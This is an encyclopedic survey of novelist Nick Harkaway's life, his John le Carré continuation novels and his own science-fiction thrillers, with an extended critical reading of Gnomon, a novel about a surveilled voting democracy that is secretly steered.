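# Nick Harkaway: career, novels and views on technology

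## From screenwriting to George Smiley: Harkaway's career

Nick Harkaway is the pen name of Nicholas Cornwell, a British novelist born in Cornwall in November 1972. He worked as a scriptwriter before publishing his first novel, *The Gone-Away World*, in 2008, and by the end of 2026 he had written ten novels and one book of nonfiction. Most of the novels are science fiction, thrillers or a mix of the two; *Gnomon* (2017) is set in a country run by constant voting and total surveillance. Since 2024 he has also published two novels about George Smiley, the spymaster created by his father, David Cornwell, who wrote as John le Carré. Le Carré, who died in 2020, had worked for MI5 and MI6, and he set the Smiley books in the Circus, his fictional version of the British secret intelligence service. Harkaway had been a novelist for about fifteen years, and had avoided Smiley's world throughout, before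 he agreed to write in it.

### Film and a change of name

Harkaway grew up partly in London, went to University College School in Hampstead and studied philosophy, sociology and politics at Clare College, Cambridge. The degree put him off politics as a career. He told Gerald Isaaman (2008) of the *Camden New Journal* that getting elected and governing are different jobs, and that the first tends to spoil the second because a candidate has to pledge himself to a party. He returned to this idea nine years later in *Gnomon*, which is set in a society that politicians do not rule.

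He went into film instead. According to a publisher's biography, he wrote scripts from 1999 to 2008, though he seems to have lost hope of it sooner. Isaaman writes that he began *The Gone-Away World* in about 2006, after deciding that his nine years in the industry had been a waste. He had wanted to write a very large film about the environment but couldn't find the money or an opening.

He had already worked on one of his father's books as a screenwriter, writing four television scripts for the producer Eric Abraham based on *Single & Single*, le Carré's 1999 novel about a son who informs on his crooked father. In *Back to the le Carré Circus* (2026), an essay for CrimeReads, Harkaway recalls a dinner in Switzerland at which the three men tried to settle what the book was about. Le Carré spoke passionately and precisely until Abraham gently pointed out that he was describing the novel he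 was then writing. Harkaway tells the story to show that authors are unreliable about their own influences. The same caution applies to him, since most of the evidence for how he came to write Smiley is what he has told interviewers while promoting the books.

He told only his wife that he was writing *The Gone-Away World*, and submitted it through an agent under the name Nick Harkaway. Heinemann paid £300,000 for it, and it ran to 532 pages even after he had cut some 25,000 words. He told Isaaman that he took a pen name because Patricia Cornwell and Bernard Cornwell dominated the C shelves in any branch of Waterstones, the British bookshop chain, and a newcomer called Cornwell would have disappeared among them. He gave the same explanation sixteen years later to Sam Briger in *After John le Carré's death, his son had the 'daunting' task*, an interview for the American radio programme *Fresh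 Air*. He added that "Nick Cornwell" is hard to say, and that abuse aimed at Nick Harkaway hurts less than abuse aimed at his real name.

The pen name did little to hide his parentage. The book trade knew who David Cornwell was, and by June 2008 some readers on Amazon were complaining that only his parentage had got the novel into print. He found the name by letting *Brewer's Dictionary of Phrase and Fable* fall open and sticking pins in the words. Harkaway was the last on a list of twenty, which also included Thomas Cantaloop. He says that by the time he noticed it more or less rhymes with le Carré, it was too late to change it.

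### The books in order

| Year | Book | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | *The Gone-Away World* | Novel |
| 2012 | *Angelmaker* | Novel |
| 2012 | *The Blind Giant* | Nonfiction, on living with digital technology |
| 2014 | *Tigerman* | Novel |
| 2017 | *Gnomon* | Novel |
| 2018 | *The Price You Pay* | Novel, as Aidan Truhen |
| 2021 | *Seven Demons* | Novel, as Aidan Truhen |
| 2023 | *Titanium Noir* | Novel |
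| 2024 | *Karla's Choice* | Smiley novel |
| 2025 | *Sleeper Beach* | Novel |
| 2026 | *The Taper Man* | Smiley novel |

*Angelmaker* was published in 2012. Some lists wrongly give 2013, probably because the novel was a nominee for the 2013 Arthur C. Clarke Award, a British science fiction prize for books published the previous year. Harkaway has also written a few shorter pieces, including a *Doctor Who* story.

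### Silverview and the letters

In 2013 or 2014 le Carré asked his son to finish any book he left incomplete at his death. Harkaway agreed, a promise he later described to CrimeReads as rash. It was easier to keep than he had feared, because *Silverview*, the novel le Carré left unpublished when he died, was a complete manuscript. Harkaway saw it through to publication in 2021. A review among The Spectator's *George Smiley* pieces credits him with "completing" the book, which overstates what he did. By his own account he dealt with the publisher's queries, did some writing in three or four places and contributed one paragraph that is wholly his. According to the biography on his website, he said at the time that he should be as invisible as possible.

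The following year he finished work on *A Private Spy*, the collected edition of le Carré's letters. His older brother Tim Cornwell had been editing it but died before it was ready.

Neither job required him to invent anything. But le Carré's will also asked the family to widen the readership of his books, and publishers and newspapers pay attention to an author when there is something new to sell. The estate therefore wanted a continuation novel, a new book about another author's characters, usually written after that author's death. Harkaway came to the family's meeting with a list of suitable writers and firm reasons for not being one of them. Before the discussion had properly started, his brother Simon asked him to write the book. Harkaway took a couple of weeks to find out whether he could.

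Nobody involved hides the commercial motive, but Harkaway also had a private one. He had watched his father, John le Carré, write for years, but they hardly ever discussed how it was done. Working with le Carré's characters offered him the apprenticeship he had missed.

### Karla's Choice

Viking published *Karla's Choice* on 24 October 2024. The novel is set in a gap of about ten years in the Smiley story. At the end of *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold* (1963), the British agent Alec Leamas and his lover die in Berlin because of an operation to which Smiley had at first agreed. By *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy* (1974), in which Smiley hunts a Soviet mole inside the Circus, his great adversary is the Moscow spymaster known only as Karla. The earlier novel never mentions Karla, whose past le Carré filled in retrospectively. Harkaway told The Bookseller, in *George Smiley rides again as Nick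 Harkaway returns to the world*, that he saw the gap as a chance to show how Karla became Smiley's nemesis.

The story begins in London in 1963, with Smiley out of the Circus and living contentedly with his wife, Ann. Susanna Gero, a young Hungarian émigrée who works at a literary agency, arrives one day to find that her employer, Mr Bánáti, has vanished. A Soviet assassin then turns up and says he was sent to kill Bánáti but has changed his mind and wants to defect. Smiley's old chief, known as Control, persuades Smiley to return for one interview. In his review of the novel, David Robarge (2025), the CIA's chief historian, takes the name Control as an allusion to MI6's habit of calling its head "C". Bánáti proves to be a Soviet agent named Róka, who is trying to rescue his son from East German custody. His appeals for help threaten to reveal who Karla really is. Smiley offers to trade what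 he has learned for a colleague shot during an escape from Hungary. Karla responds by killing Róka, and the colleague turns out to be dead already.

So the novel shows how the long duel of the later books began. It also develops Ann, whom le Carré kept mostly offstage as the unfaithful wife. Harkaway asked several of his father's readers whether she loves her husband, and all were sure she does. He set out to show how a marriage between two people who love each other could still fail. At the end, Smiley goes back to the Circus, although he could have stayed retired with her.

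Harkaway thought a small slip would prompt nothing worse than a letter from a reader, and le Carré himself had been loose with dates. A false tone would be much more serious. The worst mistake would be to make impossible a later event in what he calls the core canon: *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*, *Tinker Tailor* and its two sequels, *The Honourable Schoolboy* (1977) and *Smiley's People* (1979). He also had to avoid sounding like Mick Herron, whose *Slow Horses* novels already cover shabby, office-bound spying. He showed the draft to his wife, Clare, who manages the estate, and to his brothers, his own agent and le Carré's agent. He says he would have dropped it if they had disliked it. Few people were better placed to notice a false tone, though several of them also had an interest in the book being published.

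Harkaway's own prose is dense and playful, partly, he told Briger, because he had been determined to distance himself from his father. Le Carré's style changed over time. The first three Smiley novels are terse, in keeping with a civil service rule le Carré liked to quote (400 words, no adjectives), while *Tinker Tailor* is more roving and poetic. Harkaway expected to have to work his way towards that voice, but found he only needed to adjust his own slightly and restrain some jokes. He attributes this to hearing le Carré read each day's pages aloud at home, for an hour or two, in the years when he was learning to talk. The dates fit this explanation, since *Tinker Tailor* appeared when Harkaway was one and *Smiley's People* around his seventh birthday.

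Most critics agreed that he had caught it. *Press Reviews*, the estate's own selection of notices, contains no bad ones. *The Economist* answered the question Harkaway poses in his author's note, whether the book feels right, with a resounding yes. Stuart Kelly, in *The Scotsman*, admired how Harkaway balances what readers already know against what the characters can know in 1963. David Sexton, in the *New Statesman*, praised his command of back-story and remarked that he "assiduously plays up to expectations", which could be a compliment or a reservation. Andrew Lycett admitted that he had groaned inwardly at the news of the book, but he called it brilliant and often funnier than the original. Jacobin's *George Smiley's Second Life* (2025) found a political moral in the book, that good tradecraft cannot repair the damage cowardly leaders do.

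### The Taper Man and what comes next

*The Taper Man*, published in Britain on 5 November 2026 and in the United States on 17 November, moves the story on to 1965, well before the events of *Tinker Tailor*. The Circus has one prize source left in Moscow, a senior Red Army officer. After a British agent is shot in Helsinki, Smiley learns that the Soviets are close to identifying the officer, and the trail leads to Los Angeles. The taper man is a deep-cover agent who stayed behind there after the authorities broke up a Soviet spy ring.

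Smiley's plan is to find the sleeper and make him feed Moscow false information, so that some other Russian officer takes the blame and goes to the gulag. The plan resembles the one in *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*, where the Circus also saves its own man by ruining someone on the other side who has not betrayed anybody. The harm done by that earlier operation drove Smiley out of the service.

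The novel mainly adds America to the sequence. Smiley has to deal with the Cousins, le Carré's name for the CIA, who think of themselves as warriors, while the British watch and listen. Roy Bland, a minor figure in *Tinker Tailor*, has a substantial part as Smiley's spy in Leningrad. Ron Charles (2026), in *The Circus Is Back in Town*, singles out a brilliant African American woman whom American intelligence has sidelined because of her colour. Harkaway uses her to show how racism harmed the agencies strategically. In his CrimeReads essay, Harkaway names *Tinker Tailor* as the first influence on the book. He argues that Smiley uncovers the truth in that novel but cannot deliver justice. For justice, Harkaway turned to the Japanese crime writer Seicho Matsumoto, whose detectives patiently follow the logic of a case in a country still living with defeat.

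Harkaway told Jill Lawless of the Associated Press, in *Writer Nick Harkaway expands his father John le Carré's spyverse* (2026), that writing a Cold War story in 2026 is like "writing in the mirror". People in the book's Britain worry about national decline, Russian interference and strained relations with Washington. He finds some of the similarities to the present alarming, and some of the differences too. Two years earlier he had made the connection more firmly, telling The Bookseller that the Cold War shaped "the war on our doorstep" and that people should know more about it.

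Charles seldom reviews spy fiction because he loses track of the plots. He occasionally lost track of this one too, but it captivated him anyway. He thought it a homage that stops short of imitation, with wit that is Harkaway's own. The Spectator's reviewer judged Harkaway's confidence in taking on Smiley "entirely justified".

Harkaway has returned to television, this time as a producer. *Legacy of Spies*, a series for the BBC and MGM+ with Matthew Macfadyen as Smiley, draws on *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold* and *A Legacy of Spies* (2017), the last novel in which le Carré used the character. Town & Country's *The spy who raised me* (2026) names Harkaway and his brother Stephen as executive producers. The series was still to come in November 2026, a month after Amazon launched *Kill Jackie*, adapted from the first Aidan Truhen novel. Harkaway is also writing "at least one more" Smiley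 book, again set in the 1960s. After that, the family may invite other novelists to take over, though it has not chosen anyone yet. Harkaway told Lawless that a candidate would need great prose and, ideally, a little anger, and that he liked the idea of a woman doing it.

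## The novels apart from Gnomon

Harkaway's other novels are harder to classify than the Smiley books. In a 2014 interview with Lightspeed, he said that whenever he publishes one, there is a small argument over whether it is properly science fiction. Several newspapers reviewed *Angelmaker* and *Tigerman* as thrillers, and a couple of academic critics told him that even *The Gone-Away World*, a novel about reality-erasing bombs, was not science fiction. The label he likes best, "existential pulp", came from the website io9. The books mix ninjas, gangsters, superheroes and private eyes with serious worries about what makes a person real or good. In most of them, a few people control some invention or arrangement that everyone else has to live with.

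### The Gone-Away World

In Harkaway's first novel, armies fight with Go-Away bombs, which make their targets disappear by stripping matter of the information that makes it a particular thing. The bombs' designers did not foresee that the formless matter would stay behind and drift about the world in storms and pools. This matter, called Stuff, takes the shape of whatever the people it touches are thinking about, often with horrific results. By the end of the Go-Away War, only two billion people are alive.

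The survivors keep Stuff away with a substance called FOX. A company named Jorgmund makes it and sends it around the globe through the Jorgmund Pipe. Humanity lives in a narrow strip of safe land along the pipe, with wasteland on both sides. Because everyone constantly needs FOX, Jorgmund is in practice the only government left.

The story starts when part of the pipe catches fire. Jorgmund hires a crew of truckers who used to be special forces soldiers to put it out. The crew includes the unnamed narrator and his best friend, Gonzo Lubitsch. A very long flashback then covers their childhood, the war, and the narrator's training at a martial arts school that has a feud with a society of ninjas. Stuff can produce human beings as well as monsters, and the narrator eventually learns that he is one of these "new" people, Gonzo's imaginary friend made solid. He also learns how Jorgmund makes FOX,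 a horrific process the company has hidden from the people who depend on it.

Reviewers enjoyed the novel's inventiveness but tired of its length. Steven Poole, in *The Guardian*, compared reading it to spending a week with a hyperactive puppy. Ed King of *The Daily Telegraph* admired its imagination but thought the digressions and large cast nearly ruined the story. Linda Richards, the editor of *January Magazine*, had no such doubts and likened its humour to that of Douglas Adams. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Harkaway, Nick*, the fullest critical survey of his novels, judges that the book's excesses serve a serious purpose. King's complaint has some force, but the flashback to the narrator's childhood is more than padding, because it reads quite differently once we learn that he was imaginary for most of it. In 2009 the novel was nominated for the Locus Award for best first novel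 and the British Science Fiction Association's award for best novel.

### Angelmaker

Joe Spork repairs clocks in London and tries to live down his father, a famous gangster. When he mends an odd piece of clockwork, he sets off a secret machine designed in the years around the Second World War by a brilliant mathematician, Frankie Fossoyeur. It makes people recognise the truth. Fossoyeur hoped that people who couldn't be deceived would stop fighting wars, but the machine would destroy human minds if it were set too high.

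The villain, an old enemy of the British spies who protected Fossoyeur, wants the machine for himself. He dreams of a world that endlessly repeats his image, which would make him immortal. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the novel as a satire on the savagery of utopian thinking, and this fits Fossoyeur as well as the villain. Although only she means well, both plan to use a single device to alter everyone alive without their consent.

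Harkaway gave up mathematics at sixteen, so writing Fossoyeur, a mathematical genius, was difficult. He told Lightspeed that he read G. H. Hardy's memoir *A Mathematician's Apology* and recognised his own experience of creative work in it. He then had the other characters repeatedly call Fossoyeur brilliant and gave her an insoluble problem to solve. He says readers who accept that much will accept almost anything she builds.

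The Encyclopedia calls the plot "exuberantly overelaborated", and reviewers had said much the same of the first book. *Angelmaker* still won the Red Tentacle, the best-novel prize of the Kitschies, a set of British awards for speculative fiction. According to his agents, PEW Literary, it also won him the Oxfam Emerging Writers Prize. It lost the Arthur C. Clarke Award to Chris Beckett's *Dark Eden*.

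### Tigerman

*Tigerman*, which has no wonderful machine, is set on Mancreu, a former British colony so badly poisoned by chemical waste that the world's governments have decided to destroy it. Until they do, they treat the island as if it did not legally exist. Ships that Harkaway calls the Black Fleet gather offshore to take advantage of this. They hold data that its owners could not legally keep elsewhere, interrogation rooms whose existence governments can deny, and hospitals that transplant kidneys without checking where they came from.

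Britain has sent Sergeant Lester Ferris to the island to rest, with orders to ignore what goes on there. He befriends a clever local boy, apparently an orphan, who wants him to pay attention to it. Ferris cannot act as a British soldier, so he puts together a superhero costume and acts as Tigerman. Harkaway was becoming a father as he wrote the book, and told Lightspeed that it is basically about fatherhood. He said he would do dumber things than dress up if his child needed him to.

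The boy has learned his English from comics, films and online games, and his highest praise is "full of win". Harkaway wanted to call the novel *Tigerman Make Famous Victory Full of Win*. He dropped the idea himself because people who had not read it might think he was laughing at foreigners' English, in a book about how badly the British Empire behaved. The boy's speech also fits Harkaway's complaint, in the same interview, that many supposedly realistic novelists leave out mobile phones because phones spoil plots, and so end up writing about an "artificially constructed 1993". The sergeant and the boy first get talking because both take the batteries out of their phones.

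Harkaway was also thinking of a real island, Diego Garcia, which is a British territory in the Indian Ocean with an American base. It was in the news over claims that the CIA had used it for secret detention and prisoner flights. The work of his wife, a human rights lawyer, influenced the chapters on the Fleet. In 2014 the British government said that water had damaged key records about the island. Harkaway noted that the month of the damage had been rather dry there.

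The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says only that "ironies abound" in *Tigerman*. The largest is the hero's position, since Ferris serves Britain, which once ruled Mancreu and now, like other countries, ignores what happens there. His mask lets him help the islanders without obliging Britain to admit anything. Highbrow Magazine's *Murder Mystery Meets Sci-Fi in Nick Harkaway’s ‘Titanium Noir’* fondly recalls the novel's comedy, quoting a passage in which an exasperated pelican swallows a pigeon.

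### The Aidan Truhen thrillers

Harkaway published *The Price You Pay* in 2018, a few months after *Gnomon*, under the name Aidan Truhen. Its narrator, Jack Price, sells cocaine. When someone murders the old woman who lives downstairs, he starts asking questions, so somebody hires the Seven Demons, the most feared assassins in the world, to kill him. He sets out to kill them first. By the sequel, *Seven Demons* (2021), he leads them and they are planning to rob a bank. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the series "flamboyantly implausible", though nothing in it is strictly fantastic.

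Harkaway's first pen name never hid his identity for long, but the name Truhen fooled at least one attentive reader. In *Ian Mond Reviews Titanium Noir by Nick Harkaway*, Ian Mond (2023) recalls that he adored *Gnomon* when he reviewed it for the magazine Locus, and loved *The Price You Pay* even more when he read it later that year. He did not learn that they had the same author until he came to review *Titanium Noir* five years later. He associates Harkaway with ideas, moral puzzles and playfulness, and Truhen with tighter pacing and an open delight in plot.

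The violence is probably one reason for the second name. In Literary Hub's interview about *Titanium Noir*, *Nick Harkaway on Not Going All The Way Into The Shadows*, he said that some noir fiction has a "grotesquerie of violence" he can hint at but isn't comfortable writing. He evidently could write that kind of violence as Truhen, since Mond thought Jack Price made John Wick, the hitman of the film series, look tame.

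The television version, *Kill Jackie*, began on 2 October 2026, on Prime Video in Britain and AMC+ in the United States. Jack becomes Jackie Price (Catherine Zeta-Jones), an art dealer who left the cocaine trade twenty years ago and now has the Seven Demons after her. Tom Butterworth led the writing and Harkaway was executive consultant on the eight episodes, according to *Catherine Zeta-Jones thriller Kill Jackie confirms Prime Video date* (Morgan Cormack, 2026).

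Critics were harsh. The Daily Beast's *Oscar Winner’s Big Comeback Vehicle Crashes and Burns* called the series "pitifully derivative" and found no suspense in it, because Jackie is never in real danger. Sherin Nicole (2026), in *If AMC+'s “Kill Jackie” is a Question, We’ll Take a Stab at It*, saw borrowings from Quentin Tarantino, Guy Ritchie and the John Wick films in almost every scene, but liked the costumes, the stunts, the acting and Jackie's friendship with her assistant. Mond had also compared the novel to John Wick, as a compliment, so the resemblance predates the series. Viewers may have been more forgiving, since within a week AlloCiné's *Disponible aujourd'hui sur Prime Video* (2026) described the show as a hit in America.

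### Titanium Noir and Sleeper Beach

Mond saw *Titanium Noir* (2023) as a blend of the two styles, combining Harkaway's ideas with Truhen's pace. Its main idea is a rejuvenating drug called Titanium 7, or T7. Harkaway told Literary Hub that a dose resets the body to a physical age of about 17 and makes it 20 per cent bigger. Presumably it gets bigger because a body of that age is still growing, and the patient's is already adult-sized. A patient who grows old again can take another dose and grow by another fifth.

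The growth therefore compounds. Someone who starts at 1.8 metres stands about 2.2 metres tall after one dose and 3.7 after four. This fits well with the largest man in the novel, Stefan Tonfamecasca, who has had four doses, is almost four metres tall and can break a person's ribs with his voice alone.

Harkaway used the square-cube law to set a soft limit on how many doses of T7 anyone can take. If a body doubles in height and keeps its proportions, its weight increases eightfold but the cross-section of its bones only fourfold, so each square centimetre of bone has to carry twice the load. T7 also makes bones denser, which must help, but one heart can pump blood only so far. The treatment can damage the patient's memory too.

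In *Titanium Noir*, only about 2,000 people in the world have had the treatment, and everyone else calls them Titans. Only the extremely rich can afford it, and even they cannot buy it freely, because Tonfamecasca owns the patent and is the only supplier. George Berridge (2023), in *Among the giants*, points out that every Titan is in debt to Tonfamecasca. Tonfamecasca decides who will live for centuries, and he chooses people who already own most things.

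The advantages then build on each other. A Titan has several lifetimes to enlarge a fortune and does not have to leave it to anybody. Mond also observes that everything has to get physically bigger to accommodate the Titans. Nobody knows whether Tonfamecasca invented T7 or bought the company that did, because the very rich control and can edit the historical record, and those who were there may have lost their memories to the drug. Tonfamecasca's power depends on refusing his product to nearly everyone, whereas Jorgmund, in *The Gone-Away World*, has power because it supplies everyone with a product they need.

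The plot follows an investigation into the murder of Roddy Tebbit, a shy professor who studied the algae in the local lake and was shot in the head with a tiny pistol. He was 91, looked about half that, and stood seven feet eight inches tall, so he was a Titan, though a first-doser and an unusually modest one. The police call in Cal Sounder, a private detective who specialises in Titan cases. Cal is an ordinary man, but his former girlfriend Athena is Tonfamecasca's daughter and a Titan herself. His work puts him between Titans and ordinary people, and neither group much likes him. Near the end he suffers an injury that would have killed him, but his connection to Athena's family gets him T7, which saves him and makes him a Titan.

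Harkaway told Literary Hub that he did not mean any of this as a warning against living too long. He is frustrated by stories in which longer life always carries some hidden penalty, and he thinks that the hero of Disney's *Hercules*, offered the chance to become a god, should have said yes and used his powers to help his friends. He says the size limits are there because a fantastic story needs rules. The memory loss is harder to reconcile with his view, since it is the kind of penalty he objects to, but it mostly serves the theme of a past that nobody can check. The problems in Othrys come chiefly from one man's monopoly on T7, and the book would be very different if T7 were cheap. In SFX's *Nick Harkaway* (2023), Harkaway said he expects real biotechnology to produce big surprises over the next couple of decades, with AI speeding up the search for new drugs.

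Most reviewers noticed the parallel with today's billionaires, and Big Issue's *Titanium Noir by Nick Harkaway review* praised it as brilliantly done. Reviewers disagreed about the style. Mond admired a razor-sharp line about a woman whose eyes hold something "like gunpowder and white alcohol". Berridge, who enjoyed the book overall, quoted the same words as an example of its lapses into parody. The blog Speculiction (2023) praised the pace but found the Titans "neither drab nor exciting". The University of Sydney blog Theory-Practice was much harsher, and its post *Titanium Noir* (2024) sums up the novel as "All show, no go".

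The setting drew the most consistent criticism. Mond said the city never came alive for him, and he couldn't tell whether Chersenesos was the name of the city or of a district. Other critics seem to have had the same trouble. Berridge calls the city Othrys, while Open Letters Review's *Titanium Noir by Nick Harkaway* calls it Chersenesos and uses Othrys for the lake. The vagueness also weakens the book's politics, because readers see a good deal of the Titans' mansions and much less of the harm the Titans have done to everyone else.

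*Sleeper Beach* (2025) partly corrects this. Five years later, Cal is a first-dose Titan with a young man's face, still working as a detective and still uneasy in his new body. Martha Erskine, the head of a powerful local family, summons him to a run-down seaside town where a young woman has washed up dead. Erskine suspects one of her relatives. The sleepers of the title are poor people who come to the beach, lie down and die of torpor. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction treats the two books together as a portrait of a class system that devours its victims, and the second book shows those victims directly.

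Cal's promotion also alters the detective story. A private eye in the tradition of Raymond Chandler has little money or influence, and can at least claim to be on nobody's side. Cal is now stronger than nearly everyone he questions and belongs to the group he used to investigate. Blue Book Balloon's *Sleeper Beach by Nick Harkaway (Cal Sounder, 2)* (2025) stresses how much this changes the way he and others see him. In a reader's review, *Solid, science fiction noir*, Marek describes him as fully committed to what may be the wrong side, and rates the novel as solid though perhaps not stellar. Speculiction had not expected a sequel, since the first book seemed complete, but *Titanium Noir* ends soon after Cal receives the drug, so it took a second novel to show what he would do with it.

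## Gnomon: a country run by constant voting and total surveillance

*Gnomon* (2017) is set in Britain some time after the middle of this century. Citizens decide public questions themselves, without politicians, under an arrangement called the System, and nobody is supposed to have the kind of power that Jorgmund has in *The Gone-Away World*. An AI surveillance network called the Witness supports the System and records everyone. A gnomon is the upright part of a sundial that casts the shadow, and Harkaway uses the word for anything that sticks out of its surroundings and makes people see them differently.

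### How the System works

The System encourages but does not compel people to vote for some time each week. It assigns each voter semi-randomly to a body of about two hundred, which might decide an asylum claim, a commercial dispute or how to share out medical resources. Voters first consider the matter privately, and they stay anonymous throughout so that they don't simply follow one another. Those with relevant knowledge can show a verified marker of expertise, and the others decide how much weight to give it. The System then combines the answers mathematically.

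The whole country votes on bigger questions. During the novel, the public is considering the Monitoring Bill, which would allow permanent monitors in the skulls of habitual criminals. Polling takes a week or more, and people can change their votes until it closes.

The System words each question slightly differently for each voter, to appeal to that person's interests and conscience. Harkaway first presents this as something like good teaching, because people who understand what is at stake should choose better. *Gnomon by Nick Harkaway, Pt. 1*, on the book blog The Frumious Consortium, quotes the passage at length.

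The Witness has more than 500 million cameras, microphones and other sensors. Its algorithms examine the recordings before any human does, and act only when public safety requires it. Human Inspectors review the serious cases. If they need to know more, a machine can read and record a suspect's mind, and an Inspector can later play the recording back inside her own head. Twenty or thirty people a month go through this purely as a precaution, with hardly any evidence against them. Most come out happier and more productive, partly because the machine also treats any disorders it finds. Mielikki Neith, the Inspector at the centre of the novel, has wondered whether to ask for a reading herself.

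The System promises people safety and a real say in government in exchange for total transparency, and it seems to deliver both. Adam Roberts points out in *Of Minds & Men* that although the novel owes a lot to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, its Britain has little crime and a happy population. The Witness detects violence at home as well as in the street, so nobody has to live in fear of their own family. Clinical paranoia has also become rarer, because people no longer feel unnoticed. Jason Sheehan writes in Michigan Public's *'Gnomon' Starts Simply* that after the first fifty pages or so, he thought the System was brilliant.

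Most people in *Gnomon* take part in the system willingly and never have their thoughts scanned, which makes it less harsh, and harder to object to, than some reviewers suggest. Paul Graham Raven, in *Gnomon by Nick Harkaway*, calls the votes mandatory, and Ian Mond, in *Ian Mond reviews Gnomon by Nick Harkaway*, says every citizen's thoughts are scanned sooner or later.

### The death of Diana Hunter

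Diana Hunter, a 61-year-old novelist, is one of the few who object. She has turned her house into a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks electronic signals, and she lends books to the neighbourhood's children without recording the loans. She passes messages on paper and barters so nobody can trace what she buys. After a tip-off, the Witness brings her in and reads her mind. She expects this to take twelve hours, but the record shows that it lasted 261 hours, nearly eleven days, and that she died.

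Hunter does not consent to any of it. In her recorded thoughts, she lists the conditions the machine will correct, from psychosis to low self-esteem, ending with "maladjustment syndrome", which she says almost anyone can have. Raven notes that when the System questions dissidents, it usually finds a mental illness or social dysfunction and treats it before releasing them.

Neith, who firmly believes in the System, must find out what went wrong. She plays the recording expecting Hunter's memories, but finds other people's lives. Constantine Kyriakos, a Greek banker, meets a great white shark while diving and can then predict the markets. Athenais, an alchemist and former lover of Saint Augustine, is trying to bring her son back from the dead. Berihun Bekele, an elderly Ethiopian painter in early twenty-first-century London, is working on a computer game with his granddaughter Annie. The fourth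 narrator, Gnomon, is a single mind spread over many bodies in the far future. Another such mind sends it back through time to kill the banker, the alchemist, the artist and a librarian who seems to be Hunter.

A technician tells Neith that this is a "narrative blockade". The machine can detect ordinary lies, so Hunter has hidden herself behind lives she believes in while telling them. A professor of semiotics, the study of signs, adds that the interrogators may have responded with a counter-narrative, a story of their own inserted among hers to force her stories back together into one real person.

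The lives also have too much in common to be only a distraction. Annie's game, *Witnessed*, has constant voting and universal surveillance, and she asks whether her team has invented the most democratic network in the world or reduced government to a talent show. The Frumious Consortium's *Gnomon by Nick Harkaway, Pt. 2* (2021) suggests that Neith may be watching the beginnings of her own society.

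Annie's company is also designing a login that requires five proofs of identity: an object, a name, a secret word, the user's body and finally the user's connectome, the pattern of connections in the brain. Athenais has to cross the five rivers of the underworld, which also require five proofs. She crosses four before a wall of fire stops her. Since a wall of fire is a firewall, her journey looks very much like a computer break-in disguised as a myth.

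Neith's own world stops making sense too. In Hunter's house she meets Regno Lönnrot, an androgynous stranger, and later discovers that the Witness's cameras do not film Lönnrot. Oliver Smith, an official who took part in the interrogation, dies in an Underground tunnel, and the evidence shows that a giant shark tore him apart.

### Who steers the System

Anyone who plans to read *Gnomon* should stop here, because what Neith finds out gives away the ending.

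Five people, the Fire Judges, can secretly steer the System through something called Firespine. Smith and Hunter were two of them. One of Firespine's defenders tells Neith that the System depends on "Smart Crowds", large groups whose members think for themselves and whose combined answer is usually excellent.

Arithmetic supports this. Suppose two hundred people estimate a number, and each is as likely to guess too high as too low. If their errors are unrelated, most cancel out, and the average is typically about fourteen times closer to the truth than a single guess. If their errors are even slightly related (a correlation of 0.1 between any two people), the average is only about three times closer. Fear, prejudice and demagogues all make people err together. The defender warns that a crowd in that state could use the most complete surveillance machine in history.

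Firespine exists to prevent this. It prompts people to vote when they are likely to be wise and keeps them from voting when they are likely to be foolish. It creates fictitious people to start useful discussions. When too many voters are heading for a bad decision, it arranges seemingly chance encounters that change enough of their minds. The defender calls this nudging, which normally means arranging people's options so that most pick the one the designer prefers, without forbidding the others. The defender says Firespine moves people only slightly, towards what their better selves would have chosen anyway.

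Summaries of the plot tend to describe Firespine as a back door that the Fire Judges built into the System. The defender denies this and insists that Firespine was part of the original design, in a passage copied into FoAM's *Gnomon*, the arts and research network's reading notes. That would make the deception worse, if anything, since the System would never have been what the public thought it was. The defender also says that the System makes all the corrections by itself. But the other Fire Judges had Hunter interrogated to take back her control of Firespine, which they would hardly have needed if Firespine ran itself.

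The Fire Judges, Hunter among them, had already silenced a woman called Anna Magdalena, who discovered the flaw in the System. On the pretext that a rare form of epilepsy was making her delusional, they took her personality apart using the treatment that makes a reading seem so harmless. Hunter later regretted it and withdrew from the project.

The remaining Judges now want Neith to take Hunter's place. A connectome lock opens only for the right brain, and they believe that living through Hunter's memories has made Neith's similar enough. She pretends to agree, then goes back to Hunter's house, where she learns that Hunter is still alive and the interrogation never ended. She herself is the counter-narrative, a loyal detective whom the interrogators put into Hunter's mind to make sense of it. But Neith has come to understand Hunter so well that she takes Hunter's side. Together they defeat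 the interrogation, and Hunter escapes to bring the System down.

In the final chapters, Hunter seems much like an older Annie Bekele. If they are the same person, she helped invent what she is now fighting. That would fit her remark during the interrogation that she once believed it was the only way to avoid horror.

### Watchers and voters

The Witness takes no bribes and isn't curious about anybody's private life, so in one sense it is perfectly impartial, but this does little good if somebody else can decide what it sees. When Neith tells it that it has been compromised, it assures her that it has not. It has already admitted that it cannot imagine an attack that would beat its safeguards, since it would have blocked any attack it could imagine. She cannot easily appeal to the public either, because the public gets its news through the same network. A system cannot vouch for itself, and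 nobody else can check it if all information passes through it. This part of Harkaway's case would hold without mind-reading or futuristic AI.

The voting has a similar weakness. The rules keep voters from influencing one another, but the System writes every question, so its framing can lead two hundred people who never speak to each other into the same mistake. They are unlikely to notice, because each sees only a private version. Voters also cannot tell whether the wording is meant to help them understand a choice or to produce a particular answer, since the two can look exactly alike.

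The Monitoring Bill shows how far this could go. Early in the novel, Neith mistrusts the idea of implants but suspects that everyone will eventually have one. Much later, Firespine's defender tells her that, according to the System's studies, the implant is desirable and inevitable. She may have formed her earlier suspicion herself, or the System may have led her to it. The implants would also let the System correct people's brains directly, so it would hardly need to persuade them.

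Harkaway portrays the Fire Judges as a worried, rather helpless group, not as monsters. They call themselves "secret civil servants", and Neith is horrified to find that they are nothing more. Their fear of what a frightened majority might do is reasonable, but their secrecy condemns them, because people cannot correct or dismiss rulers they don't know about, and whoever inherits Firespine will have the same power and possibly worse intentions. Neith concludes that without an honest Witness the System is "a perfect prison", however fair most of its decisions are.

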